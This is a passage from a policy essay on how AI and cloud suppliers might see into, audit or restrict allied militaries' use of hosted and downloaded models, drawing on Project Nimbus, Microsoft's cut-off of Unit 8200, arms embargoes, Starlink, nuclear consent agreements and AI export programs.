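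An internal Google report from early 2021 predicted that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the software, according to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google hired to examine the deal, advised it to withhold machine learning and AI tools from the Israeli military. The Intercept reported in 2022 that Israel's defence ministry could use Google's full range of AI tools.

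The contract also created a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would train with Israeli security agencies, take part in joint drills and receive government information that they could not share with Google. Google could therefore face the same problem as Microsoft, with cleared staff who cannot tell headquarters everything they know.

Google has not described what it can see today. It answered The Intercept's questions only by repeating that its own terms apply. The most detailed document predates the contract, so it is good evidence of what Google expected but weaker evidence of what happened afterwards. Google says Nimbus is not meant for highly sensitive or classified military work. According to the internal documents, a separate contract was to handle classified work.

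León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that a company which admits it cannot carry out regular checks is acting against the whole idea of due diligence. EFF's *Google and Amazon* (2026) calls waiting for definitive proof in these circumstances "willful blindness". The criticism is fair because Google knew about the gap and signed anyway. It would be less fair to a company that had no warning of abuse when it offered an army ordinary privacy terms. Google could have asked for a right to investigate credible reports, although it might have lost the contract by insisting on one.

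### What a company can read when it hosts the model

A supplier can see the most when it hosts the model. The model has to process the text of a question to answer it, so that text must be readable somewhere on the supplier's machines. The supplier can keep a copy, run software that looks for forbidden uses, and have staff read whatever the software flags. OpenAI's cloud-only arrangement with the Pentagon depends on this kind of access.

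The provider may learn more about how a ministry uses its model from the ministry's software than from its analysts. An analyst's question about a fuel depot looks much the same whether the aim is to watch the depot or bomb it. But software usually sends standing instructions with every request that describe the model's task. If these change from "translate this message" to "rank these buildings by military value", the provider has strong evidence of a new use.

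A cloud provider won't know what a military does with a model's answers. If officers copy a translation into a separate targeting system, the provider's records won't show it. The company that trained the model may see even less than the company that hosts it. OpenAI, for example, had no contract with the Israeli military that would let it ask questions, because the military's requests went through Azure.

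Customers can also remove much of this visibility:

| Protection | What it hides from the supplier | What the supplier can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption on the way to the provider | Nothing, since it protects against outsiders | Everything that reaches its machines |
| Encryption with keys the customer holds | Stored files, as long as the provider cannot use the keys | The account, the amount of storage, the times of use, and any text its machines must unlock to process |
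| Confidential computing, which locks data inside the processor while it works | Questions and answers, if the customer controls the software running there | How much computing the customer uses, and when |
| A contract that forbids logging | Past questions and answers | Requests as they arrive, and totals for billing |
| An air-gapped system | All use | Purchases, repairs and requests for help |

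Under a no-logging contract, a provider can still filter out forbidden requests as they arrive. But if a newspaper reports six months later that the ministry used the model to pick targets, the provider has no logs to check. Customer-held encryption keys can similarly prevent a cloud company from inspecting stored data. Microsoft, for example, could not open a suspicious archive without the customer's keys, even if its contract allowed it to.

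### Downloaded weights

Once a defence ministry runs a model's weights on its own machines, the company that trained the model receives no data about its use. The company may still hear of that use from a journalist, a defector or a ministry engineer who asks for technical help. Anthropic was in the same position with the Pentagon's version of Claude.

A supplier could still monitor the data centre that runs the model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) builds on proposals to verify what a data centre does from the traffic on its external network link, without relying on the chips inside. The ministry would have to allow monitoring equipment on that link, and someone would have to interpret the traffic. This would not work for an air-gapped system, which has no external link.

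### The buyer's objection

Armed forces have a strong reason to refuse such monitoring. An intelligence service's questions to an AI model reveal whom it is watching, which languages it cannot read and what it does not yet know. A foreign company that keeps those questions becomes a target for hostile intelligence services, and one with several allied customers would hold several countries' secrets in one place. The company's own government might also obtain the data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American company controls, even if it is stored abroad.

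Israel's conduct suggests that buyers take the danger seriously. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Israel asked for the hidden payment signals in the Nimbus contract because it feared that foreign law enforcement might obtain its data. Even if Israel had something to hide, as critics may argue, the fear would be just as reasonable in a Danish ministry with nothing to hide from a court. The ministry would still need to keep a great deal secret from Russia and perhaps, when it negotiates with Washington, from the United States.

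Usage records can reveal military activity even if they leave out the content of what the military sent or received. The Associated Press used internal company data to show how steeply the Israeli military's use of AI rose after the Hamas attack. A similar rise the night before an allied offensive would be useful to an enemy who saw the records.

The objection is weakest for chips. The address of a military data centre may be secret, but a timed signal reveals only its rough location, and IAPS stresses that its method lets owners prove a claim about location without letting anyone monitor them unilaterally. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) goes further, proposing a chip that works out its own position and reports only that it is in a permitted area. Some foreign buyers may still distrust American chips that respond to outside servers. After Congress began considering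 chip tracking, the Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's processors, and the company denied that they contained kill switches.

### Ways to check without handing over secrets

The ally could check its own military's use. Many allied countries already have officials who inspect their intelligence services. In Britain a senior judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, oversees how the agencies and the armed forces intercept communications, and publishes an annual report. Such an official could read the defence ministry's records and tell the supplier only whether the ministry had kept to the agreed uses, so no secrets would leave the country.

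A supplier that used the country's own inspectors would be relying on the state it was trying to check. That is reasonable if the inspectors can publish findings their government dislikes, and much less so if they answer to the defence minister. The inspectors also enforce their own country's law, so parliament or the ministry would have to give them the extra job of enforcing a foreign company's terms, which some politicians would find humiliating.

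Summary statistics would require less of the ally. Each month the ministry could report how many requests it had sent for translation, summaries, planning and targeting, without revealing any of them. Someone would have to sort the requests, though, and software makes mistakes. If the ministry sends a million requests a month and the software wrongly marks one in a thousand as targeting, it will raise 1,000 false alarms, and a person with the right clearance would have to read each one to dismiss it. Statistics would work better for detecting a large change, such as a new targeting program that sends thousands of requests a day, than for detecting a single forbidden use. The ministry would also have to delay its reports enough to avoid revealing the pace of operations.

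Outside auditors are the third possibility. Avellar and Grunewald want the Commerce Department to accredit private auditors for chip exports, because the department has too few staff to do the work itself, but no such system exists yet. For military use, the auditors would need clearances from the ally and the trust of the supplier. Letting the customer choose them is risky, given the "friendly" auditor in the Supermicro indictment, but Microsoft's control over its own investigation is a reason not to leave the choice entirely to the supplier either.

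The most promising arrangement might combine auditors with sealed records. The ministry would log every request on its own machines and give the supplier only a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that reveals nothing useful about the contents but no longer matches if anyone alters the log. If credible reports of misuse appeared, auditors whom both sides had accepted in advance would open the logs for the relevant days and compare them with the codes. This could work even on an air-gapped system, because an official could carry the codes out on paper. It would not detect a second copy of the model that the ministry ran without a log, which a ministry that held the weights could make in minutes.

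## Whether supplier restrictions change what armed forces do

If auditors find in the hypothetical ministry's logs that it has been choosing targets with a model it promised to use for translation, the supplier can forbid that use or withdraw the model. The ministry might then stop choosing targets with AI, or it might switch to another company's model and continue.

Microsoft's action against Unit 8200 is the only well-documented case of a company withdrawing cloud and AI services from an ally because of how its forces used them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from restrictions on weapons and on services such as shared intelligence and satellite internet. Suppliers can cut off those services remotely, much as they can a hosted model.

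### Restrictions on weapons

In June 1964 President Lyndon Johnson warned Turkey, which was preparing to invade Cyprus, that it could not use American-supplied weapons there without American consent. Turkey called off the invasion. The consent rule may have contributed, but Johnson also warned that NATO might not defend Turkey if the Soviet Union became involved, and Turkey's shortage of landing craft may have mattered just as much.

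Turkey had landing craft by July 1974, when it invaded Cyprus after a Greek-backed coup there. The US Congress responded with an arms embargo, effective 5 February 1975, and demanded progress towards a settlement. The Turkish air force ran short of spare parts, but Turkey kept its troops on the island, where they remain. In July 1975 Turkey took control of American installations on its territory, including listening posts that monitored Soviet missile tests. Congress eased the embargo that October and ended it in 1978.

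Turkey also bought arms from West Germany and Italy, and in 1975 it set up Aselsan, a maker of military radios that is now the country's largest defence company. A different embargo might have achieved no more, because a Turkish government that withdrew from Cyprus would have had to explain to voters why it was abandoning the Turkish Cypriots.

The American suspension of cluster munitions to Israel had a much narrower aim. These weapons scatter bomblets, some of which don't explode on impact and can kill civilians later. Israel had reportedly promised to use the American-supplied ones only against fortified military targets, and only if at least two Arab states attacked it. The Reagan administration suspended deliveries of cluster artillery shells in July 1982, after Israel used them in Lebanon, and the ban lasted until 1988.

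Israel already had stocks when the United States banned the supply of cluster munitions to it, so the ban could do little about the war that had prompted it. Israel's state arms maker later developed its own bomblet, but it might have done so without the ban, because Israel had wanted its own arms industry since France stopped supplying it in 1967. In the 2006 Lebanon war Israel fired up to four million bomblets, by UN estimates, including American and Israeli types. The State Department told Congress in January 2007 that Israel might again have broken its promises.

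Ukraine obeyed American limits for longer. When Washington sent HIMARS rocket launchers in 2022, Kyiv promised not to fire them into Russia. In December of that year, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had secretly altered the launchers so that they could not fire long-range missiles. In May 2024, President Biden allowed Ukraine to use American weapons against Russian forces just across the border near Kharkiv. He lifted the limit on longer-range missiles that November, and Ukraine first fired them into Russia on November 19.

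Ukraine still attacked targets deep inside Russia throughout this period, using drones it built itself. From January 2024 it repeatedly hit oil refineries. According to the Financial Times, American officials asked it to stop because they feared higher oil prices, but the attacks continued. The restriction therefore controlled how Ukraine used American missiles but had little effect on which targets it chose. It did protect some targets, such as hardened bunkers, which drones cannot easily destroy with their much smaller warheads. The restriction's effect is hard to measure because Ukraine had few long-range missiles and would have needed drones anyway.

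Germany's promise to Switzerland had a similar result. Germany obeyed the Swiss refusal to let it pass on Gepard ammunition, but it found another way to supply Ukraine. In February 2023 it ordered 300,000 rounds from Rheinmetall, which set up a new production line in Germany. The first rounds reached Ukraine in September, about 17 months after Switzerland first refused. In the meantime, Ukrainian crews had less ammunition for guns that were shooting down Russian drones. The refusal preserved Swiss neutrality, as the law intended, but it also gave Germany, a loyal customer, a reason to buy elsewhere.

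### Research on arms sales as influence

Political scientists have tried to move beyond such stories by studying larger samples. Sislin (1994), in *Arms as Influence*, collected 191 American attempts between 1950 and 1992 to use arms supplies to make another country comply with American wishes. He classed each attempt as a success or a failure and estimated statistically how much each of sixteen possible influences changed the odds of success.

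American attempts to influence another country were more likely to succeed when the United States offered promises or rewards, and when it wanted to change the country's foreign policy. They were also more likely to succeed when the country had a civilian government or got more of its arms from the United States. Attempts in the first half of the Cold War, when American power was generally greater, succeeded more often than later ones.

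These are only tendencies. Turkey in 1975 had a civilian government, depended heavily on American arms and faced a demand about foreign policy, yet it refused to comply. However, the embargo was a punishment and came fairly late in the Cold War.

Sislin's sample, like any of this kind, includes only attempts at influence that left a record, and researchers must judge whether the other government would have acted the same way without them. Washington also chose when to apply pressure. The results would exaggerate the power of arms supplies if it mostly pressed countries that it expected to give way, and understate that power if it mostly pressed allies already determined to defy it.

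A later study by Sullivan, Tessman and Li of American military aid between 1990 and 2004 found that recipients generally cooperated less with the United States as their aid increased. One explanation they considered was "reverse leverage", in which the United States gives a country a lot of aid because it needs that country, which can therefore ignore American wishes. This is plausible for a country that hosts an important base. It may also explain why the Pentagon was so slow to report how Saudi Arabia used American support in Yemen.

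In 2007, researchers at SIPRI and Uppsala University examined 27 UN arms embargoes and found that the target's behaviour improved in about a quarter of them. Most of those embargoes targeted governments and armed groups in civil wars, so they are a poor guide to how a friendly state would react.

Krause (1991), in *Military statecraft power and influence in Soviet and American arms transfer relationships*, distinguishes three kinds of influence that suppliers seek: bargaining power, structural power and hegemonic power. Counting successful demands mainly captures bargaining power. It can miss how an air force that trains on American aircraft comes to plan its wars as Americans do. AI could have the same effect. If a defence ministry's analysts spent five years asking an American model what mattered in intercepted messages, the company that trained the model might influence their judgement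 without forbidding anything.

### Intelligence and satellite services

The United States paused military aid to Ukraine on 3 March 2025, three days after President Trump quarrelled with President Zelensky in the Oval Office. On 5 March American officials confirmed that they had also stopped sharing intelligence. Two days later the American satellite company Maxar said the US government had suspended Ukrainian users' access to a programme that supplied commercial images.

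On 11 March, within eight days of losing military aid, Ukrainian negotiators in Saudi Arabia accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and Washington ended the pause at once. But Zelensky had already offered a truce in the air and at sea on 4 March, before the intelligence pause became public, and Ukraine had other strong reasons to repair its relationship with its biggest supporter. The main reason Ukraine accepted may have been the pause in weapons deliveries or the quarrel itself. Russia did not accept the ceasefire.

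The military effects are also disputed. Ukraine had held part of Russia's Kursk region since August 2024, and Russian troops recaptured its main town, Sudzha, by 13 March 2025. A Ukrainian officer told Time magazine that the pause had cost hundreds of lives. However, Russian drones had been attacking the only good supply road for weeks, and many analysts thought the Ukrainian position was already collapsing. Ukraine could also get some images and intelligence from European governments and companies. The pause probably made the retreat more costly, but a week is too short to separate its effect from that of Ukraine's other problems.

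Washington suspended intelligence cooperation again in October 2026, which suggests that officials thought the earlier suspension had worked, or at least had done them little harm.

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in Crimea, and they lost their connection to SpaceX's Starlink service. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his biography of Elon Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage. Isaacson corrected his account after Musk said there had been no coverage there and that he had refused an urgent request to turn it on. Ukraine attacked Sevastopol with sea drones in October 2022. The drones' makers reportedly added other means of communication, and by early 2024 Ukrainian sea drones were sinking Russian warships in the Black Sea.

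Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a shutdown of Starlink coverage during Ukraine's autumn 2022 offensive in the Kherson region, and that Ukrainian troops failed to surround a Russian position as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Ukraine still took the city of Kherson that November, so if the report is right, the shutdown delayed the Ukrainian advance and perhaps let some Russian soldiers escape.

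In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had never intended Starlink to be a weapon and had taken steps to stop Ukraine from controlling drones with it. Ukrainian forces kept attaching terminals to drones anyway. SpaceX could have disconnected all the terminals, but Ukrainian hospitals, command posts and artillery units used the same kind, and a ban on drone use is difficult to enforce because that use looks much like the others from a satellite.

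The sharpest effect came when SpaceX restricted Russia's use of Starlink. Russian units had been using terminals bought through third countries. In early February 2026 Ukraine and SpaceX began allowing only registered terminals to work inside Ukraine, and many Russian units lost their connection within days. Later that month Ukraine recaptured about 200 square kilometres in five days, according to AFP's analysis of maps by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. The institute thought Ukrainian forces had probably taken advantage of the disconnection. Russia was also restricting Telegram, an app its soldiers relied on, so the loss of Starlink may not fully explain Ukraine's gains.

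### After Microsoft cut off Unit 8200

Microsoft disabled services used by Israel's Unit 8200 on 25 September 2025, but the unit appears to have already moved its archive of Palestinian phone calls out of the Netherlands. It seems to have done so within days of the Guardian's first article on 6 August, according to a later Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. More than two months before the cut-off, senior cyber officers were asked at a briefing whether the army was ready for American companies to stop supplying it, and one replied "Of course", according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft's ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott*.

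*Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (Manila Bulletin, 2025) reports that an anonymous Israeli security official told the AP there would be "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the armed forces. Israel's defence ministry said it had acted in advance to prevent harm, according to All Israel News. Both had a reason to play down the effect, since admitting damage would have encouraged campaigners to demand the same restrictions from other companies. Ynetnews, however, wrote that there was "no easy alternative" and that moving the data, adapting to a new platform and retraining staff could take months.

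Evidence that a supplier's restriction did some damage emerged a year later in a US court case. US prosecutors accuse Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza, of taking part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, collected 50 recordings of calls on two phone lines and gave six of them to the FBI. According to a Shin Bet document reported in The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, Israeli authorities have been unable to reach the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft blocked the cloud services that held them. Al-Muhtadi asked the court to halt authentication of the six recordings.

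This account rests on one news site's reading of court filings. If it is correct, the backups were incomplete, or they contained copies that an intelligence officer could use but a court might question. The official's claim could still be true, because he was talking about military operations. The filing concerns the Shin Bet, which is separate from Unit 8200. Microsoft's cut-off seems to have affected an agency it had not named as its target, and a criminal case unrelated to mass surveillance.

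Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the archive to Amazon, which did not comment. A later Guardian article, quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, still described the move as planned. No public report has established that the move happened or that the unit stopped collecting calls.

Amazon was at least a realistic alternative to Microsoft. *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, a Jerusalem Post summary of a November 2026 Guardian investigation, reports that the army uploaded the photographs early in the war and told Amazon in early 2024 that it wanted to use its facial recognition software. The documents describe other large transfers, including sensitive intelligence. Moving from Microsoft was probably easier than it looked in September 2025, because the army already had data on Amazon's servers and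 presumably had staff trained to use its services.

The restriction may have made the surveillance harder to restrict. If the calls did go to Amazon, Amazon says it has no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud, and its Nimbus contract reportedly forbids it to cut Israel off.

The army's wider move from Microsoft to Amazon and Google is only limited evidence of a reaction to the cut-off. According to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, the Israeli government had been encouraging public bodies to switch since 2021, when Microsoft lost the Nimbus tender. The cut-off may only have sped up a move the defence ministry had been putting off.

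### Substitutes, speed and scope

The cases differ in whether the user had a substitute, how soon the restriction hurt, and how much of the relationship it covered.

| Restriction | Substitute | When it hurt | What it covered | What the user did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 1975 | European sellers, for some items | Over months | Most arms supplies | Kept its troops in Cyprus and took over American installations |
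| Cluster shells to Israel, 1982 | Existing stocks, later its own bomblets | Slowly, if at all | One type of weapon | Used cluster munitions widely again in 2006 |
| Ukraine's long-range strikes, to 2024 | Its own drones | From the start | One use | Obeyed, and attacked Russia with drones |
| Swiss ammunition, 2022 | A new German production line | Within months | One transfer | Obeyed, and replaced the ammunition |
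| Intelligence for Ukraine, March 2025 | European sources, in part | Within days | Intelligence, images and military aid | Accepted a ceasefire proposal |
| Russian Starlink terminals, 2026 | Slower or less reliable links | Within days | Unregistered users | Lost ground soon afterwards |
| Unit 8200, 2025 | Amazon and Google | Little visible military effect | One unit's storage and AI services | Moved its data beforehand |

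Whether the user has a substitute seems to matter most. Users that had one, or could build one, mostly kept pursuing the same aim. The hypothetical ministry could fairly easily replace a hosted translation model with an open-weight one. A supplier would have more power over a cyber-defence unit that relied on the best available model for finding software flaws, because nothing else would do the job as well.

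A sudden restriction does more damage, but only if the user has not prepared. Microsoft spent almost six weeks on its second review before it acted, which was reasonable for a company that wanted to be sure of its evidence, but Unit 8200 needed only a few days to move its data. A supplier that wants to change an ally's conduct therefore has a reason to act without warning, though doing so would confirm the fears of every other ally that depends on it. Fair procedures, such as giving notice and hearing the customer's side, would make the arrangement more acceptable but give a dishonest customer time to copy its files.

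The effect of a restriction seems to depend on its scope. Ukraine and Germany both obeyed limits on one use or one transfer, probably because losing the supplier would have been worse, and then achieved much of what they wanted in another way. An AI customer might do the same. If the company hosting a model forbade target selection, a defence ministry could keep using that model to translate messages and run a Mistral model on its own machines to rank targets. The company would have kept its product out of air strikes, which some supporters of company limits would count as success, but the strikes would still go ahead.

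Broad restrictions create more pressure, but governments have tended to use them for larger political aims than making an ally's soldiers more careful. Congress wanted a settlement in Cyprus, and Trump wanted Ukraine to negotiate. A broad cut-off is also a clumsy way to stop one practice, because the ally loses translation, logistics and missile warnings that may protect civilians. An ally that has something the supplier needs, such as a listening post, can also retaliate, as Turkey did.

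### Uses that nobody attempted

Seven cases cannot firmly establish any of this. Journalists and historians chose them because somebody defied a restriction, suffered from it or complained in public. A limit that an ally quietly respected for thirty years would rarely make the news. The four oldest and most familiar kinds of restriction apply to weapons, which take years to replace, whereas a ministry can sometimes change its AI model in an afternoon. Four of the seven cases come from one war, in which Ukraine depended unusually heavily on American help.

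The cases also provide little evidence about restrictions that work by stopping people from proposing something. American officers have attended planning meetings with allies for decades, and allied lawyers know what their purchase agreements forbid. A Norwegian planner who wants to send American missiles to a neighbour may drop the idea after one conversation with a lawyer. An analyst in the invented ministry may never suggest connecting the translation model to a targeting system because the usage policy forbids it. If either restriction worked in this way, researchers would have no event to count.

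When armed forces do not do what a supplier forbids, the restriction may have made no difference. Ukraine might have fired few American missiles into Russia before November 2024 even with permission, because it had so few. The Pentagon used Claude under Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare for most of 2025 without treating the ban as a security risk. Its officers may have given up plans because of the ban, or they may have had none. To find out, researchers would need to see the proposals that ministries rejected and the reasons they recorded, which most ministries keep secret.

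## Whether allies can agree the terms in advance

A supplier's restrictions can influence military planners only if the planners know what they are. Allies could agree on these restrictions in advance. The supplier's government would approve certain military uses for a period of years, rule out others, and promise to follow an agreed procedure before stopping the service. It would then have an option other than cutting the ally off suddenly or allowing every use. Governments already trade weapons and nuclear fuel on roughly these terms.

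### Advance consent for nuclear fuel

In 1977 Japan had just built a plant at Tokai to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The fuel came from the United States, so Japan needed American consent to process it. President Carter, who was trying to discourage the use of plutonium worldwide, objected. After months of talks he let the plant process 99 tonnes over two years, which made it hard to plan for a plant meant to run for decades.

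An agreement in force since 1988 replaced this case-by-case bargaining with advance consent. It allowed Japan, for an initial 30 years, to reprocess American-origin fuel at listed plants and send used fuel to Europe for reprocessing without asking again. In return Japan accepted a ban on any military use, inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and American approval for activities outside the list. Since 2018 the agreement has continued indefinitely, although either side can end it with six months' notice. Either government may also suspend its consent if it sees a serious risk to its security or a serious risk that nuclear weapons will spread. That decision must be made at the highest level of government, and the suspension must last no longer than necessary. The United States does not appear to have used this right.

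The European Community resisted for longer. In 1978 Congress told the President to renegotiate older agreements so that partners would need American consent to reprocess spent fuel. The Europeans refused, and presidents signed a waiver every year to keep nuclear exports going. The agreement with Euratom, the European nuclear authority, that took effect in 1996 formally gave Washington the right of consent, but also gave the Europeans long-term consent to reprocess at listed plants. South Korea wanted similar freedom, but its 2015 agreement instead set up a joint commission to discuss the question, so being an ally did not guarantee good terms.

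The United States gave up its veto over each shipment but kept some influence over Japan's plutonium. Japan had accumulated about 47 tonnes by 2018, far more than its reactors could use. American officials expressed concern, and Japan promised not to exceed that amount and to reduce the stock.

Nuclear agreements are easier to write and enforce than an AI agreement would be, because they forbid all military use instead of separating acceptable military uses from unacceptable ones, and because inspectors can weigh plutonium. But an AI agreement could adapt their list of approved plants by approving named systems, such as "the translation system on these servers", rather than purposes, which are easy to interpret broadly. The ministry would have to ask before connecting the model to anything else.

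### Arms trade with Australia and Britain

AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, is a closer precedent because it concerns weapons. The Department of State (2024) amended ITAR, the American arms export rules, to let approved companies and government agencies in the three countries trade most military goods, services and technical data without a licence.

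Australia and Britain had to tighten their own rules first. Australia, for example, made it a crime to pass controlled technology to many foreigners without a permit, which worried universities that employ foreign researchers. Crowell & Moring's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption* concludes that the two countries' changes met the conditions Congress had set. Companies in both countries must also pass a government review and sign compliance terms. More than 700 organisations had done so by the time the rule became final, according to the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025).

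The United States gave up its case-by-case review of trade among approved users and no longer asks them for form DSP-83, the American end-user certificate. It still requires its consent for transfers to any other country, including transfers of weapons that an Australian company builds from American designs, and it kept a list of excluded technology. The State Department compared three months of licence requests with the list and found that about 18 per cent would still have needed a licence. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average.

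Companies had asked for the exemption to apply wherever the three armed forces deploy. The department refused because Congress had limited the exemption to the three countries' territory, but it added a narrower one for equipment that contractors need to support the troops on site.

If the hypothetical ministry that searches intercepted messages were Australian, the exclusions would affect it. Classified help with classified electronic intelligence equipment still needs a licence, even if the American company supplies only advice. The department explained that it wants a say in how foreigners use American expertise as well as American hardware. The ministry would not need the exemption to buy an ordinary language model, which is not on the Munitions List.

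AUKUS also shows that allies may accept advance consent without extra inspections of how they fight. The US government decided whom to trust and what to exclude, and left the conduct of operations to the Australian and British governments. That would satisfy people who want the buyer to decide among lawful uses, but not those who want the supplier's government to check for misuse.

### AI deals that already carry conditions

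In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. American officials feared that G42's Chinese connections would let Beijing obtain American technology, so the two companies signed an assurance agreement developed with the American and Emirati governments. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment and follow rules on security and customer checks. Microsoft told Reuters that it could seek financial penalties against G42 through arbitration in London, without relying on Emirati courts. The publicly described terms mainly concern China and protecting the technology, and set no specific limits on the Emirati armed forces.

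The American government attached similar conditions to its own licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors each if they met security and reporting requirements. Woodward and Rogoyski say the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in exchange for access. Neither Gulf state has a mutual defence treaty with Washington comparable to NATO's, and American officials had reason to bargain harder with them than with Denmark. Even so, the officials seem to have asked little about military use, although both countries' air forces had bombed Yemen with American support.

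The validated end-user scheme is a more regular procedure. It lets foreign companies vetted by BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, receive certain products without a licence for each shipment. BIS opened the scheme to data centres in 2024. Avellar and Grunewald note that approved data centres, unlike other chip buyers, must keep inventory logs and file reports twice a year. Like other checks on chips, these records would not show what an army had computed.

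The US government is trying to organise such sales through the American AI Exports Program. According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, President Trump ordered the program in July 2025 and the Commerce Department launched it that October. Groups of companies assemble complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and the government promotes selected packages to foreign buyers.

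The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) lists defence among the possible applications. Officials consider the end use and end user when they choose packages. Selected companies may get financing help and faster licensing, but they are not guaranteed a licence. The terms protect American interests in some detail. American content should normally make up at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value, and packages may not include open-weight models from China. A foreign company can supply the models only in exceptional cases and only for its own country, which might let Mistral take part in a French package. The call contains no promise to buyers that service will continue.

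NATO's arrangement with OpenAI is the clearest case of a hosted service for an alliance. NATO's communications agency gives the alliance's core institutions access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes the purpose as "authorized security work" by trusted defenders, such as finding software flaws and testing fixes. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes) a month. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026) reports that the EU's cyber agency and its counterparts in France, Germany and Poland also have access.

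It will be hard to keep this arrangement purely defensive. Crossed Swords, the November exercise in Tallinn where participants built AI agents, has traditionally trained people to break into networks, and finding a flaw takes much the same work whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. Anadolu Ajansı's *OpenAI, siber güvenlik modellerini NATO'nun erişimine sunacak* reports that OpenAI emphasised its adherence to NATO's principle of responsible and secure use, but that principle is so broad that an inspector would have little to check.

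The US government also influences who may become a customer for the strongest models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that leading developers other than Anthropic have accepted the government's right to approve customers for their most advanced systems. Stanciuc describes the government alternating between export controls and wider allied access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected defenders its Mythos model. Government approval covers military and intelligence customers, but it concerns whether they get the model, and there is no published list of what they may do with it.

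| Arrangement | Military use | Who checks | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 | No specific limits in the terms described publicly | Microsoft | Microsoft under its contract, or Washington by refusing chip licences |
| Chips for G42 and Humain | Announced conditions concern security and reporting | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department |
| Validated data centres | No general limit on allied forces | The operator keeps logs, and BIS reviews its reports | BIS |
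| American AI Exports Program | Defence applications allowed | Officials, before they select a package | The Commerce Department can refuse a licence |
| OpenAI and NATO | Authorised cybersecurity work | OpenAI chooses trusted users, and NATO's agency manages access | OpenAI by closing access, or Washington by order |
| Approval of customers for the strongest models | Case by case | American officials, before access | Washington, informally or by order |

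In all six arrangements, the American side does most of the checking and can end the deal. Most of the checks concern who holds the technology, which American officials have mainly tried to keep from China. The arrangements therefore show that foreign buyers will accept logs, reports and on-site security rules in exchange for access, but they do not yet show whether an allied ministry would accept limits on its own operations.

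### Proposed guarantees

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate guarantees of access, alone or in groups. Governments that supply AI would publish the criteria for restricting it, consult allies before acting, exempt allies where possible and provide remedies if something went wrong. Woodward and Rogoyski compare these guarantees with agreements on the supply of energy and defence equipment. The Pentagon has arrangements with more than a dozen allies under which each side tries to prioritise the other's urgent defence orders, but the arrangements are generally not binding.

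They also suggest writing continuity guarantees into American export packages, along with a right to buy a fallback. Contracts with companies should provide for notice and a transition period. If a government has to restrict a dangerous model, the developer should have a way to keep serving allied cyber agencies, critical infrastructure operators and cyber incident response teams while it closes general access.

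Woodward and Rogoyski propose that allies bargain for such guarantees using what they control, such as ASML's chipmaking machines. A small country would have little to offer alone, so it has good reason to negotiate through the EU or NATO.

The proposals mainly protect the buyer. If Washington promised continued access without setting conditions on use, it would be allowing the nearly unrestricted use that supporters of government consent object to. A balanced agreement would also need terms that protect the people an ally might harm.

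### Five terms and one ministry

Suppose the ministry uses a hosted American model to translate and search intercepted messages. Washington then orders the company to stop serving foreigners, as it did in June 2026, for reasons unrelated to the ministry. Suppose also that, a year after service resumes, the ministry secretly connects the model to a system that proposes targets, despite having promised not to.

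| Term | Would it have prevented the surprise cut-off? | Would it have stopped the forbidden use? |
|---|---|---|
| Listed forbidden uses | No | Only if officials obeyed the list |
| Notice before withdrawal | Yes, if the American government was bound as well as the company | No, and it would give the ministry time to copy its files |
| Joint review body | Only if Washington had to wait for its decision | It could order a halt once somebody reported the breach |
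| The ally's own inspectors | No | Probably, if they could read the logs and were independent |
| Copy of the model in escrow | No, but the ministry could resume work within days | No, and it could make the forbidden use harder to stop |

Listing forbidden uses costs the least and is more effective than the table suggests. An officer who wanted to connect the two systems would need engineers, money and probably a lawyer's approval, and the people asked to provide these could cite the signed list as a reason to refuse. But if the minister had ordered the connection, the list would make little difference unless someone outside the ministry enforced it.

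A notice period is hard to agree on. The ministry could reasonably ask for six months, the time the Pentagon allowed itself to stop using Claude, but Washington would not accept that if it believed a model was helping criminals break into hospitals. The two sides could treat a dangerous function separately from the rest of the service, so that the company would block requests about attacking software at once but keep translation running for the full notice period. In June the Commerce Secretary exempted some trusted partners after two weeks. If officials had already agreed which allied systems would qualify, those systems might never have gone offline.

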